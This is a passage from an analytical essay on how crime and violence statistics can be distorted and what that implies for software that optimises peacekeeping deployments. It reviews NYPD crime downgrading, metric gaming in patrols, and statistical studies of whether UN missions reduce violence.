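Officers who spoke out helped to expose the practice. Adrian Schoolcraft recorded supervisors telling whole shifts not to take robbery reports from victims who would not return to the station house, and an internal investigation later confirmed his allegations. In 2011 the police commissioner appointed three former federal prosecutors to review the department's audits. Their 2013 report estimated that the 2009 figures should have included another 619 felony assaults, on top of the more than 16,000 already recorded (DNAinfo, *NYPD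 Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded*, 2013). Morganteen (2013) reported that the 2009 figures were also missing more than 2,000 grand larcenies.

Eterno and colleagues asked 1,770 retired officers whether they personally knew of colleagues changing reports to make crime look lower. Of those who retired before CompStat, 30.3 per cent did, compared with 34.5 per cent of those who retired between 1994 and 2001 and 55.5 per cent of those who retired later. The survey relied on memory, and about half the people invited did not answer. If the answers are roughly right, manipulation was common before CompStat and grew mainly after 2001. Officers who retired after 2001 also remembered more pressure to reduce crime figures and less pressure to report them accurately.

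Defenders of the police figures have strong evidence that New York's fall in crime was real. *The City that Became Safe* (Zimring, 2011) compared those figures with records the police did not control. The health department's homicide counts matched the police trend almost perfectly over 19 years, during which homicide fell by 82 per cent. Insurance claims for car theft fell by just over 90 per cent, close to the 94 per cent fall in the police figures. *Managing Crime Counts* (Smith and Purtell, 2006) found that the police department's audits were more robust than those of eight other large forces. However, the city's police foundation paid for the study, and the researchers did not observe the audits.

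Both sides can be right because some crimes are easier to hide than others. A dead body or the theft of an insured car leaves a record outside the police department, while officers have more discretion over an assault or a stolen suitcase. Eterno and colleagues note that emergency-room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline. Changes in hospital use or record-keeping might explain part of the rise.

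Errors of a few per cent can easily reverse a comparison between two precincts or two months, which is the kind an optimiser would make, though they cannot explain an 80 per cent fall in crime. The first figures released can be wrong even when nobody cheats. *Crime is mostly down in NYC* (Lane, 2026) reports that the department first announced a 3.4 per cent fall for the second quarter of 2025, which an audit reduced to 0.5 per cent. An analysis of 95 monthly reports from 2018 to 2025 found that the department had later revised the figures in every one upwards. Many revisions are routine, such as when a shooting victim dies weeks later. But software that compared this month's first figures with last year's audited ones would keep showing improvements that had not happened.

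### What each objective would reward in peacekeeping

A peacekeeping mission could use any of several indicators it already reports as an optimiser's objective. The table shows how five of these objectives could fail.

| Objective | Weak link to harm | Extreme values | Changed figures | Opponents' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More patrols completed | Patrols go where attacks are rare | Visits become too short to help | Units log a brief drive as a patrol | Attackers wait until the patrol has passed |
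| Fewer recorded incidents | Isolated attacks go unrecorded | Zero may mean that nobody dares to report | Staff log attacks as ordinary crime | Attackers threaten witnesses |
| Fewer deaths | Rape, beatings and abductions do not count | Zero may mean that everyone has fled | Officials list dead civilians as fighters | Groups switch to abduction or extortion |
| More civilians who report feeling safe | People may misjudge the danger | Unanimous answers may reflect fear | Interviewers skip dangerous villages | Armed men tell people what to answer |
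| Fewer attacks on peacekeepers | Civilians' safety does not count | Zero is easiest to reach by staying on base | Units report attacks as accidents | Groups threaten patrols to keep them away |

Judging a unit by how many patrols it completes gives it a reason to avoid dangerous areas. If a loop on safe roads takes two hours and a trip to a threatened village takes six, a unit with 12 hours can complete six patrols on the safe roads but only two to the village. Something similar happened off the coast of South Vietnam in 1964, when American advisers began to judge patrol boats by how many fishing vessels they searched. According to a Vietnamese naval officer whom Moïse cites, the boats moved to crowded fishing grounds and away from areas where they were more likely to find insurgents.

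In its *Evaluation of United Nations Police in Peacekeeping Operations* (2026), the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services found that patrols broadly matched the places with the most recorded crime. But in the Central African Republic, 52 per cent of incidents and only 9 per cent of patrols took place at night. Kinshasa, the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had 1 per cent of the country's incidents and 20 per cent of its patrols. The causes include fuel shortages, security rules and government restrictions, so these patrols were not necessarily badly planned. However, an optimiser could maximise the number of patrols without correcting these imbalances.

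Software designed to minimise attacks on peacekeepers would give them even more reason to stay away, because it would add to the penalties for acting. OIOS's *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014) found that missions reported an immediate response to only 101 of 507 attacks on civilians between 2010 and 2013. In most cases no peacekeepers were there at the time. One interviewee told the evaluators that there were "penalties for action, but no penalties for inaction", a remark that became widely known, according to the International Peace Institute's *OIOS Factsheet* (2020).

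Counting incidents can also lead a mission to tolerate coercion. Suppose two armed groups fight over one district and attack civilians 12 times a month. A single group fully controls the next district. It takes a share of every harvest and forces young men to work for it, but it attacks civilians only twice a month because few people dare to resist. An optimiser that minimised attacks would rate the second district as a success. It might recommend that the mission leave the first district so that one group could win, since attacks would then fall from 12 a month to perhaps two. Minimising deaths could lead to the same recommendation.

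The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) graded hamlets on control, so a silent hamlet under the National Liberation Front got the worst grade, even though a count of incidents would have made it look safe. But the HES treated government control as good in itself, and an impartial mission also has to notice when government soldiers coerce people. Surveys can help if they ask about specific things, such as whether people can reach the market without paying armed men, though people under a group's control may still be afraid to answer honestly.

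### Harm that arrives after the score

A system that optimises only for next month's score will miss harm that takes longer to appear. Suppose a mission moves a unit from district C to district D. Attacks in D immediately fall by three a month. Attacks in C stay the same for three months while armed men make sure the soldiers have gone, then rise by five a month. After three months, the move seems to have prevented nine attacks. After a year, it has prevented 36 attacks in D and caused 45 in C, a net increase of nine.

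In the fourth month the system will detect rising violence in C, but it will not count the increase against the decision it made months earlier. It may treat C as a new emergency and send the unit back. Giving some weight to later months may not correct this. If each month counts half as much as the one before, the move still appears to prevent almost five attacks.

The drawback of a longer horizon is that a twelve-month score takes a year to arrive, and by then a ceasefire or a bad harvest may have changed both districts. The mission should at least keep measuring violence in C after the unit leaves. Researchers would need to compare places within a war to learn how quickly violence returns after a real withdrawal.

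### Whether a weighted set of indicators solves the problem

Combining several indicators into one score, Σₖ wₖMₖ, where Mₖ is an indicator and wₖ is its weight, helps in some ways. A survey may expose a commander who hides attacks, and a unit that stays on base will lose points for not patrolling. Independent sources also make false figures easier to detect, as the insurance claims did in New York. If the indicators' errors are unrelated, they will partly cancel out.

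Combining several measures of violence does not cancel out errors that share a cause. In a district that one armed group controls, recorded incidents, deaths and attacks on peacekeepers may all be low because of that control, and adding them together makes the district look even safer.

An optimiser also tends to raise whichever indicator is easiest to raise. Suppose the score gives one point for each completed patrol and ten for each attack prevented. If a mission could use the same soldiers and fuel either to run 12 extra patrols on safe roads or to prevent one attack, the software would choose the patrols because they earn 12 points instead of ten.

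According to War on the Rocks, the American command in Vietnam collected more than 180 metrics, and its commander knew the limits of the body count. The worst distortions still occurred in the field, where the body count created perverse incentives and what superiors rewarded mattered more than the official list of indicators.

A field experiment in present-day Vietnam supports the same conclusion. *Do subnational performance assessments lead to improved governance?* studied an index that scores provincial governments on several dimensions. Because the survey could cover only 30 of the country's 63 provinces in 2010, researchers paired similar provinces and chose one from each pair at random. Almost every dimension improved in the chosen provinces, but the gains lasted only for administrative procedures, the one dimension the central government was prioritising at the time.

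*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that adding more indicators would be enough for a very capable system. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent maximising an incomplete objective does worse than one following an uninformed policy, unless the objective contains an astronomical amount of information. An agent with limited capabilities can still do better than the status quo. Software that assigns forty patrol units has far fewer ways to cause harm than the agents in the proof, so an imperfect score may be good enough for it. A mission can reduce the risk further by limiting how many units the software may move at once and requiring minimum visits to every district. It could also keep one measure, such as an independent village survey, out of the score and use it only as a check.

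Data about violence can't determine how much weight each kind of attack should get. Suppose that patrolling a market road would prevent five attacks on civilians a year but lead to two more attacks on peacekeepers. The patrol is worthwhile only if an attack on peacekeepers counts less than 2.5 times as much as an attack on civilians. The traders who use the road would probably choose a lower ratio than the governments that send the soldiers would. Those governments may make the final decision whatever the software recommends, since OIOS found in 2014 that they and mission leaders controlled in practice when troops used force.

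## Comparisons between wars with and without peacekeepers

Even with complete records and a sensible objective, an optimiser would need an estimate of how much violence peacekeepers prevent. Much of the statistical research on that question compares whole wars that had a UN mission with whole wars that did not. The results are more useful for the Security Council's decisions than for a force commander's, though developers of software for commanders might still be tempted to use them.

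### Hard cases and willing governments

The UN tends to send peacekeepers where peace is fragile and civilians are in danger, which makes missions look less effective than they are. But it also needs the host government's consent. A government may invite peacekeepers because it already expects violence to fall, a possibility that Ratner raises in *Peacekeeping Work*, and the mission then gets credit for a decline that would have happened anyway. *The Role of Foreign Aid in Procuring and Sustaining*, which covers up to 163 conflicts between 1947 and 2011, also found evidence that the prospect of development aid helps win acceptance for peacekeepers. If the aid also reduces violence, a simple comparison will wrongly attribute that reduction to the peacekeepers.

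Suppose a mission always lowers the chance that a war will restart by 10 percentage points, and that 30 per cent of the countries without a mission return to war. The apparent effect depends on which countries get the missions:

| Where the UN goes | Relapse there without a mission | Relapse there with a mission | Relapse in other countries | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 50% | 40% | 30% | +10 points |
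| Governments ready for peace | 20% | 10% | 30% | −20 points |

In reality the UN does some of both, so the comparison alone does not reveal whether it overstates or understates what missions achieve.

Early studies disagreed, according to Fortna's *Does peacekeeping work*. Doyle and Sambanis found that some kinds of mission improved the chances of peace two years after a war, while traditional peacekeeping, in which lightly armed troops monitor a ceasefire, had no effect. Amitabh Dubey applied more sophisticated statistics to the same dataset and found that peacekeeping had no significant effect on how long peace lasted. *Why Peace Endures* (Caplan, 2017) reports that Fortna estimated that UN missions cut the risk of peace breaking down by about half between the end of the Cold War and 1999.

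### Matching countries that look alike

Gilligan and Sergenti (2008), in *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?*, used matching to try to make their results depend less on the choice of method. They paired countries where the UN had intervened with similar countries where it had not, and compared how long peace lasted. Missions that arrived after a civil war helped peace last, but those that arrived during a war had no detectable effect.

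Leavitt and Miratrix, in *A Matching Guide*, use the same data to teach the technique. An analyst first estimates each country's propensity score,

e(x) = P(D = 1 | X = x),

which is the probability that a country with characteristics x gets a mission. The characteristics here include the last war's length and death toll, the country's population and its ethnic divisions. If two countries had the same chance of a mission and only one got it, the analyst treats the difference as luck and compares them as if a coin had decided. In one of the guide's simpler matches, Sierra Leone, which had a mission, is paired with Niger, which did not. Both are in sub-Saharan Africa and had the same score on a scale of democracy.

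The data cover 19 countries with a UN mission and 68 without. When Leavitt and Miratrix matched on the full list of characteristics, five of the 19 and 36 of the 68 had no acceptable match. The remaining countries provided about as much information as 17 matched pairs. Gilligan and Sergenti matched differently, so this is not a test of their result, but any method would have to work with the same few wars. Dropping the unmatched countries also means the result doesn't cover them, and a country too unusual to match may be one the Council cares about most.

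Matching also cannot adjust for differences that nobody recorded, such as how tired each country's rebels were of fighting.

### Troops and civilian deaths, month by month

Comparing wars only by whether a mission was present treats a few dozen observers the same as an army. In African civil wars between 1989 and 2014, the largest UN deployment in Uganda was 81 people and the largest in Sudan was 33,558. For *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013) therefore collected monthly figures on the number of UN troops, police and observers in Africa's armed conflicts from 1991 to 2008, and compared them with monthly civilian deaths. Larger numbers of troops and police were associated with fewer killings, and the reduction was substantial for missions with several thousand troops and several hundred police.

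More observers, by contrast, were associated with more killings. Chae's *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians* summarises two explanations: unarmed observers cannot stop an attack, and their arrival may prompt fighters to seize what they can before stronger forces come. Observers may also increase the number of recorded deaths, because their job is to document what fighters do.

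In 2014 Matthew Kocher reanalysed the study's data and found little evidence that peacekeeping had affected violence against civilians. Violence had typically started to fall before the peacekeepers arrived. Hultman and colleagues posted a reply in March 2015. Chae sides with them, pointing out that they had already added a variable for the Security Council resolution that launches a mission, and that their interpretation of the results had not changed.

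That variable helps but may not be enough. Suppose peace talks begin in a war and monthly deaths fall from 100 in January to 80, 60 and then 40 in April. The Council votes at the start of March. Troops arrive in May and change nothing, so deaths stay at 40.

| Period | Average deaths a month |
|---|---|
| Before the vote (January and February) | 90 |
| After the vote, before the troops (March and April) | 50 |
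| With the troops (from May) | 40 |

A regression without the resolution variable would compare 40 deaths a month with the earlier average of 70 and estimate that the troops prevented 30. Adding the variable reduces the estimate to 10, but the true figure is zero. The variable captures a sudden change at the vote better than a decline that began during the talks.

Kocher also suggested that fighters may have held back because they knew peacekeepers were coming, which would also explain the timing. In that case, the decision to send a mission reduced the violence, and a study that starts counting when the troops land will miss that effect. The timing is a good reason to doubt the size of the 2013 estimates, but it does not show that the missions achieved nothing.

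Later work has tried to make the comparison fairer. Bara (2025), in *Protection of Civilians in Partnership Peacekeeping*, used four models to analyse monthly data on African conflicts from 1993 to 2023. One included every conflict, and another only those that had peacekeepers at some point. A third matched months with peacekeepers to months without them that had followed similarly heavy fighting. The fourth compared each period of conflict only with itself, to test whether deaths fell as personnel increased. This removes the influence of anything that stays constant during a conflict, such as mountains or a colonial border. But peace talks start and stop, so even the fourth model's estimate of the effect of peacekeepers could include the effect of negotiation.

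Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, reviewed the quantitative research and concluded that, despite well-known problems, it showed a remarkably strong link between peacekeepers and lower violence. Fortna was reviewing a field she had helped to build, and many of the studies cover the same wars, so a bias from consent could affect most of them. But the results hold for several outcomes and methods, which would be surprising if peacekeeping had no effect. Walter and colleagues wanted researchers to study next which practices, kinds of personnel and mandates work, and under which local conditions, which an optimiser would also need to know.

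### Simulating a different UN policy

*Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations* (Hegre, Hultman and Mokleiv Nygård, 2019) estimates how much conflict there would have been between 2001 and 2013 if the UN had followed other policies, which is close to what a deployment optimiser does. An earlier version, *Simulating the Effect of Peacekeeping Operations 2010–2035* (Hegre, Hultman and Nygård, 2011), applies the same idea to the future.

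The method begins by sorting each country in each year into one of three levels: no conflict, minor conflict or major conflict. By UCDP's usual thresholds, a minor conflict causes 25 to 999 battle deaths in a year and a major one causes at least 1,000. A regression on past data then estimates the probability of each level in the following year,

P(Sₜ₊₁ = k | Sₜ, Xₜ, Mₜ),

where S is the level of conflict, X stands for predictors such as population, and M describes the peacekeeping mission, if there is one, by its budget and mandate.

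The researchers next choose a policy to simulate, such as ending all peacekeeping in 2001 or sending missions with strong mandates to most conflicts. The computer assigns missions according to the policy and uses the estimated probabilities to draw each country's conflict level for the next year at random. That result becomes the starting point for the year after. The computer repeats the simulation through the final year many times and averages the results, which the researchers can then compare across policies.

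Small differences in yearly probabilities accumulate. Suppose a country in a major conflict has a 70 per cent chance of still being in one a year later without a mission, and a 50 per cent chance with one. The chance that the conflict stays major without a break for three more years is 34 per cent (0.7³) without the mission and 12.5 per cent (0.5³) with it.

Hegre and colleagues estimated that spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates from 2001 to 2013 would have reduced major conflict by up to two-thirds and saved 150,000 lives, compared with no peacekeeping. That is about $15 billion a year, roughly three times the current peacekeeping budget, or $1.3 million per life saved. PRIO's *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here's How We Tabulated This* reports that three or four more countries would have been in major conflict in 2013 without the missions the UN actually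 deployed. In their 2011 simulation, Hegre and colleagues found a strong effect only for missions with robust mandates.

An optimiser would add one step, an automatic search for the policy with the least simulated conflict. Both procedures need the regression to estimate what missions cause, which requires a strong assumption. Among countries with the same level of conflict and the same measured predictors, the UN's decision to send a mission, and the strength of that mission, must be unrelated to how the conflict would otherwise have developed. If the 50 per cent figure is lower than 70 because missions go to countries whose leaders are ready to settle, the simulation will wrongly apply that reduction to every war in which it adds peacekeepers. Running the simulation more times would reduce the random variation in its results but not this error.

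The regression may understate the benefits of peacekeeping missions in general, because the UN goes to hard cases. This is less clear for strong mandates, which the Security Council may find easier to approve where the host government and the major powers already agree. The simulated policy also sends strong missions to countries whose governments might never have accepted one, and the historical data cannot show how those missions would have fared.

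The general case for peacekeeping can hold even if the estimates are substantially wrong. If missions saved only half as many lives as the simulation suggests, each life saved would cost about $2.7 million, and governments might still think the money well spent. The search for the best allocation is more sensitive to error because it depends on differences between wars, and a bias that varies from one war to the next can change their ranking.

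### When a rota decides how many peacekeepers go

All these methods adjust for confounders that researchers have measured. An instrumental variable can also deal with unmeasured ones. It is something that changes the number of peacekeepers, is unrelated to how the war would have gone without them, and affects violence only through them.

*The Promise of Peacekeeping* (Carnegie and Mikulaschek, 2020) identifies a possible natural experiment in the rotation of African members of the Security Council. Central and North Africa take turns holding one of the Council's non-permanent seats, as do Southern and Eastern Africa for another. The Council's presidency passes to a different member each month in alphabetical order. A member can use its position to press for more peacekeepers in its own region, so the size of a mission may depend partly on a rotation that was fixed without regard to the war.

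The Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how this might work. Gabon held the Central and North African seat in 1998 and 1999 and urged the Council to support African efforts to end the war. Its successor, Tunisia, did not make Congo a priority. Cameroon, which had repeatedly received refugees from its neighbours, took the seat in January 2002, and later that year the Council expanded the mission to 8,700 personnel.

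*The Promise of Peacekeeping* uses 2,894 monthly observations of countries in civil war between 1989 and 2014. Its first stage estimates how much the rota changes the number of peacekeepers. According to the appendix, a country had about 603 more peacekeepers when its region held a Council seat (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 20 to 1,190), and about 608 more when its region held the presidency.

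The estimates also imply that about 30 fewer civilians died each month in such a country when its region had a seat. If the seat reduced deaths only by adding peacekeepers, dividing one change by the other gives the effect of each peacekeeper:

β = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0]) ≈ −30 / 603 ≈ −0.05.

Z indicates whether the region had a seat, D is the number of peacekeepers and Y is the number of civilian deaths. The study also adjusts for differences between countries and over time. The table gives the study's results converted to monthly deaths per 100 extra peacekeepers, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

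| Comparison | Change in deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, adjusting for each year | −1.0 | −2.6 to +0.6 |
| Council seat, adjusting for each year | −7.7 | −13.8 to −1.6 |
| Council seat, main model | −4.9 | −9.0 to −0.8 |
| Council presidency, main model | −3.4 | −6.7 to −0.1 |
| Council seat, main model without Congo | −2.2 | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| Council presidency, main model without Congo | −1.4 | −2.4 to −0.4 |

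(Ratner gives figures of 12 for the seat and 17 for the presidency, several times higher than those in the appendix.)

Ordinary regression gives a much smaller estimate of the effect than the rota-based method does, as we would expect if the UN sends more troops when violence is getting worse. But the rota-based estimates are much less certain.

The rota has only a modest influence on mission size. The strength of an instrument is measured with an F statistic, which by a common rule of thumb should be at least 10. It is 15.2 for the seat in the main model and 8.3 for the presidency. Both figures are calculated as if each month were separate evidence, although a mission's size in one month is mostly its size the month before. A rough calculation that allows for this, using one of the appendix's alternative standard errors, gives about 4 for the seat. With an instrument that weak, the intervals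 in the table are probably too narrow.

The result also depends heavily on Congo, which accounts for 42 per cent of the civilian deaths in the data. Leaving it out cuts both main estimates by more than half. The researchers had already left out the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, because its 497,229 recorded deaths exceeded those in all the other observations combined. This was reasonable, but it means the estimates do not cover the worst failure of civilian protection in the period.

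Ratner reports that peacekeepers reduced killings by rebels but had essentially no effect on killings by governments. A mission that needs the host government's permission to stay has a reason to confront rebels more firmly than government soldiers. However, other regression studies associate larger UN missions with fewer killings by governments, so this difference is not settled. If the difference is real, an optimiser that counted all one-sided violence together would estimate an average effect. In a war where the army commits most of the killings of civilians, that average could greatly overstate what another thousand peacekeepers would achieve.

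### What else a Council seat might change

The condition that the seat affects killings only through peacekeepers is called the exclusion assumption. Data can cast doubt on it but cannot prove it. A government on the Council might also attract aid, push for sanctions, arrange peace talks or draw attention to massacres in a neighbouring country. If any of these saved lives, the estimate of the peacekeepers' effect would include those lives. Gilligan and Sergenti argued in 2008 that instrumental variables were unsuitable for studying UN missions, because the results would largely reflect the assumptions behind them.

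Carnegie and Mikulaschek checked several of these routes and found no significant link between the rota and UN sanctions, mediation, aid or foreign troops fighting in the war. This is reassuring, but some of the estimates are imprecise. A seat was associated with a 5-percentage-point rise in the chance that foreign troops were involved, and the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point fall to a 13-point rise.

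In their account of Congo, a summit of Central African countries brought together the presidents of Congo and Rwanda in June 2002, while Cameroon was on the Council. A peace accord followed in July, and Rwanda withdrew its troops in September. If Cameroon's seat gave the region's diplomacy more weight, it may have saved lives without any extra peacekeepers. Even if the timing was a coincidence, it could distort the estimate. Each rotating seat had only about 13 two-year terms over the whole period, too few for coincidences in the deadliest war to average out reliably.

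### Where the next battalion should go

Even if the exclusion assumption holds, an instrumental-variable estimate applies only to the deployments that the instrument changed. The Council rota had no detectable effect on whether the UN authorised a new mission, so the result applies to changes in the size of existing missions. The rota also affected some missions much more than others. The deployments in Burundi, Chad and the Central African Republic did not follow the expected pattern at all, though they were small.

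With effects that are proportional to the number of peacekeepers, the estimate is a weighted average in which each war counts according to how many peacekeepers the rota moved there. Consider three invented wars:

| War | Peacekeepers added by a Council seat | Monthly deaths prevented per 100 peacekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 6 |
| B | 100 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

The instrumental-variable estimate would be

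(900 × 6 + 100 × 2 + 0 × 10) / 1,000 = 5.6 deaths prevented per 100 peacekeepers.

A battalion of 800 would prevent 48 deaths a month in war A, 16 in B and 80 in C. It would prevent the most deaths in C, but C contributes nothing to the estimate because no Council member ever got more troops sent there. An optimiser given only the average would predict about 45 deaths prevented a month in each war and have no basis for ranking them.

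With a different statistical model, the optimiser could rank the wars, but it would have no better evidence for doing so. In the basic form of Bara's models, an extra thousand peacekeepers changes expected deaths by the same *percentage* in every war, so software that relied on it would always select the deadliest war, just as the model for siting outposts selected North. Carnegie and Mikulaschek's model instead assumes that each peacekeeper prevents the same *number* of deaths everywhere. Both are reasonable ways to estimate an average effect. But neither was designed to rank wars, and an optimiser that used either for that purpose would be relying on an assumption about how peacekeepers' effects vary between wars, not a finding.

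The effect of adding peacekeepers may also depend on how many are already there. In Ituri, a district of eastern Congo, about 700 UN troops could do little in the spring of 2003 against militias that greatly outnumbered them. They mostly guarded UN staff and the civilians who sheltered at UN bases. By November the UN had 4,500 troops there, with attack helicopters and armoured vehicles, and they kept the main town secure and spread out to seven other locations. A European force had calmed the town in between, so the extra UN troops may not explain all of the improvement. Carnegie and Mikulaschek nevertheless think the increase in numbers allowed the mission to deter attacks. If they are right, one more battalion might achieve little where the UN has 700 soldiers facing several thousand fighters, but a great deal where it is just short of the strength it needs.

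## Comparisons between places within a war

Studies that compare places within a war are the closest to a deployment optimiser's task, because a force commander chooses between districts of one country. Two districts of eastern Congo share a government, a UN mandate and any peace talks under way, so none of these can explain a difference between them. But commanders usually choose where to send soldiers based on the violence there or the state of the roads.

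### Where peacekeepers go

*On the Frontline Every Day?*, by Ruggeri, Dorussen and Gizelis, tests whether peacekeeping missions station their troops where the fighting is or where they can easily get to. It divides eight African countries into cells about 50 km across and records which cells had peacekeepers in each year from 1989 to 2006.

Both explanations were partly right. A cell was more likely to get peacekeepers if it had seen fighting two years earlier, though fighting one year earlier made no significant difference. An extra six hours' travel from the nearest town of more than 50,000 people cut the odds of a deployment by about 80 per cent. Cells with fighting were no more likely to get peacekeepers than peaceful cells when both were more than about four hours from such a town. UN officials told the researchers that in 2011 troops in Liberia still visited some remote areas briefly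 by helicopter instead of patrolling them regularly.

Other studies found shorter delays. Beber (2021) reports in *Do Peacekeepers Contain Conflict?* that Fjelde, Hultman and Nilsson found that local deployments tended to grow within six months of attacks on civilians. The political scientist William Nomikos reports in *Research Design*, a chapter of a book on peacekeeping in Mali, that the UN sent troops to the country's most violent districts without a long delay.

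Deploying to accessible places can make peacekeepers look more effective than they are if rebels are strongest where the roads are worst. The effect of a delay in deployment is harder to predict because it depends on whether violence persists until the troops arrive.

### What the maps leave out

Researchers mostly learn where peacekeepers were from maps in the UN Secretary-General's reports. The Geocoded Peacekeeping Operations dataset (Geo-PKO), which Cil and colleagues introduced in 2020, converts these maps into a record of deployments for every UN mission from 1994 to 2020. The UN issues the maps irregularly. *In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng 2025) reports that 17 per cent of missions have one map a year and 46 per cent have four or more. Beber adds that maps are more common at the beginning and end of a mission, that they usually show the strength a unit should have, not what it actually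 has, and that they don't show patrols.

The gaps between maps can change the estimated effect of a base on attacks. Suppose a town has no base on the January map but has one on the next map, in September. The town suffers ten attacks a month through April and four a month from May. If the base opened in May, attacks fell by six a month at that point. An analyst who compares monthly averages from January to September will estimate a fall of 3.75 if they assume the base opened in February, and a fall of three if they count it only from September.

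Some researchers fill the gaps with the UN's monthly troop figures. Zeng uses whole years to avoid guessing the month, and counts a cell as having peacekeepers all year if any map that year shows them there. This is reasonable for studying the long run, but a commander who moves patrols every week needs finer data.

The UN probably has better records. Beber thinks daily figures for each base likely exist, at least for many missions. He expects patrol records to be worse, partly because troop-contributing countries have strong incentives to report the patrols that their orders required. Beber suggests researchers could send their code to the UN, which would run it on confidential data and return only the results. An optimiser inside a mission could use those data directly, but they would still include any false patrol reports.

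### Ending local fighting and preventing it

In *Winning the Peace Locally*, Ruggeri, Dorussen and Gizelis used the same eight countries to study what peacekeepers achieve once they arrive. They looked at fighting between governments and rebels, and estimated two probabilities for each cell:

P(Yₜ = 1 | Yₜ₋₁ = 0) and P(Yₜ = 1 | Yₜ₋₁ = 1),

where Yₜ is 1 if the cell had fighting in year t. The first is the chance that fighting breaks out in a cell that was peaceful the year before, and the second is the chance that existing fighting continues.

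To compare similar places, the researchers sorted cells into bands by travel time, population, terrain and other characteristics, and kept only those with a counterpart in the same bands. This cut the number of yearly observations without peacekeepers from 14,146 to 1,005, and the number with peacekeepers from 736 to 622. In the matched sample, peacekeepers reduced the probability that fighting lasted another year by 14 per cent. They reduced the probability of a new outbreak by about 2 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

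The chance that fighting would continue also depended on the number of peacekeepers. In the researchers' simulations, it was 90 per cent with none, 75 per cent with 20 and 48 per cent with about 500. Adding troops beyond 500 made almost no difference.

An optimiser that relied on this curve would split 500 soldiers into 25 outposts of 20, some of which rebels could overrun. According to the curve, putting all 500 in one cell lowers the chance of continued fighting there by 42 percentage points, which ends 0.42 local conflicts on average. Putting 20 in each of 25 cells lowers the chance by 15 points in each, which ends 3.75 on average. The curve probably has this shape partly because commanders sent 20 people only where they thought 20 would be safe and useful.

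The matching did not include how intense the fighting had been or whether it was already fading. To allow for unmeasured differences like these, Ruggeri and colleagues also modelled the deployment decision and the fighting together. In one version they used the fact that the number of peacekeepers available in Africa affects deployment differently near a capital and far from it. The effect on continued fighting remained, but its coefficient was −1.94, compared with −0.74 in the version without this information, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

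### Rebels, governments and flare-ups

Fjelde, Hultman and Nilsson (2019) studied attacks on civilians during African missions from 2000 to 2011 that had mandates to protect civilians. According to Beber, they found that local peacekeepers protected civilians against rebels but not against government forces. A peacekeeping base on a road may stop a rebel raid, but government soldiers can often close the road.

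Hunnicutt and Nomikos got the same result for rebels when they used similar missions. When they included all the missions in their dataset, the effect on rebels disappeared or reversed, and government forces were more likely to start committing atrocities where the UN was present. Peacekeepers may provoke governments, but the UN may also send them where it expects governments to attack. An optimiser's estimate of how well peacekeepers protect civilians from rebels could depend on which missions its developers included.

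Beber calls the local evidence that peacekeepers prevent bloodshed "relatively brittle and contingent". Many researchers reply that peacekeepers go to the most violent places, so the true effect must be better than the estimates suggest. Beber points out that this assumes violence would otherwise have stayed in the same place. Within a war, fighting often moves or dies down before the troops arrive.

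In a hypothetical war, nine out of ten towns suffer two attacks in any month and one in ten has a flare-up with 22, so the average is four. Flare-ups are brief and occur at random. The mission sends troops to the towns with 22 attacks, but they take six months to arrive and have no effect.

| | Attacks when the mission decides | Attacks when the troops arrive | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns that get troops | 22 | 4 | −18 |
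| Other towns | 2 | 4 | +2 |

In a before-and-after comparison, the troops appear to prevent 18 attacks a month in each town they are sent to, even though they have no effect. Analysts often subtract the change in the other towns to make such a comparison fairer, but here that raises the figure to 20. An optimiser trained on these records would keep sending troops to towns where flare-ups had already ended.

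Troops may also push violence elsewhere. Beber reports that Peitz and Reisch found such displacement in eastern Congo between 2000 and 2014. Ruggeri and colleagues, however, found no significant rise in new fighting near peacekeepers, and existing fighting nearby tended to end sooner. Both findings may be right, since the first study covers one region and the second covers battles in eight countries.

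### Fewer violent years, then more deaths

Zeng, an economist at UCLouvain in Belgium, followed cells across Africa from 1994 to 2020, using Geo-PKO and UCDP's record of fatal events. Zeng excluded 9,507 of the 12,431 cells because they had neither a fatal event nor peacekeepers. The main analysis also omits 80 cells where peacekeepers left and later returned, so it covers 436 cells that hosted peacekeepers and 2,408 that never did.

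Cells that ever hosted peacekeepers had a fatal event in 19.0 per cent of years, compared with 6.1 per cent in other cells. Both figures cover the whole period, including years before the peacekeepers came and after they left, so they mainly show that the UN goes to violent places.

To estimate what the peacekeepers changed, Zeng used an event study, which lines up the cells by the year in which peacekeepers first arrived. In simplified form, the model is

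Yᵢₜ = μᵢ + δ(country, year) + βₖ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ,

where Yᵢₜ is the outcome in cell i and year t, and βₖ applies only to cells that are k years from the arrival of peacekeepers. The term μᵢ absorbs lasting features of a cell, such as its distance from the capital. The δ term absorbs anything that affects a whole country in a given year, such as a ceasefire. X stands for unusual rainfall and temperature, and ε for everything else.

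The baseline is the year before peacekeepers arrived. Suppose the chance of a fatal event in Congolese cells that received peacekeepers fell from 30 per cent in that year to 18 per cent three years after arrival, while in Congolese cells without peacekeepers it rose from 12 to 14 per cent over the same period. The estimate for year three would be (18 − 30) − (14 − 12) = −14 percentage points. This is the effect of the peacekeepers only if the chance would have changed by the same number of percentage points in both groups had no peacekeepers arrived.

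Zeng's estimates for the chance of at least one fatal event include these:

| Years since peacekeepers arrived | Difference from the year before arrival |
|---|---|
| −2 | −8.9 points |
| 0 | −9.1 points |
| 1 | −14.1 points |
| 5 | −12.2 points |
| 10 | −20.7 points |

The first row shows that the chance of a fatal event was 8.9 points lower two years before the peacekeepers arrived than one year before. The fall in the first year therefore only brought the cells back to about where they had been before violence jumped. If the jump was temporary, violence would have fallen without the peacekeepers, but if it would otherwise have kept rising, they achieved more than the table shows.

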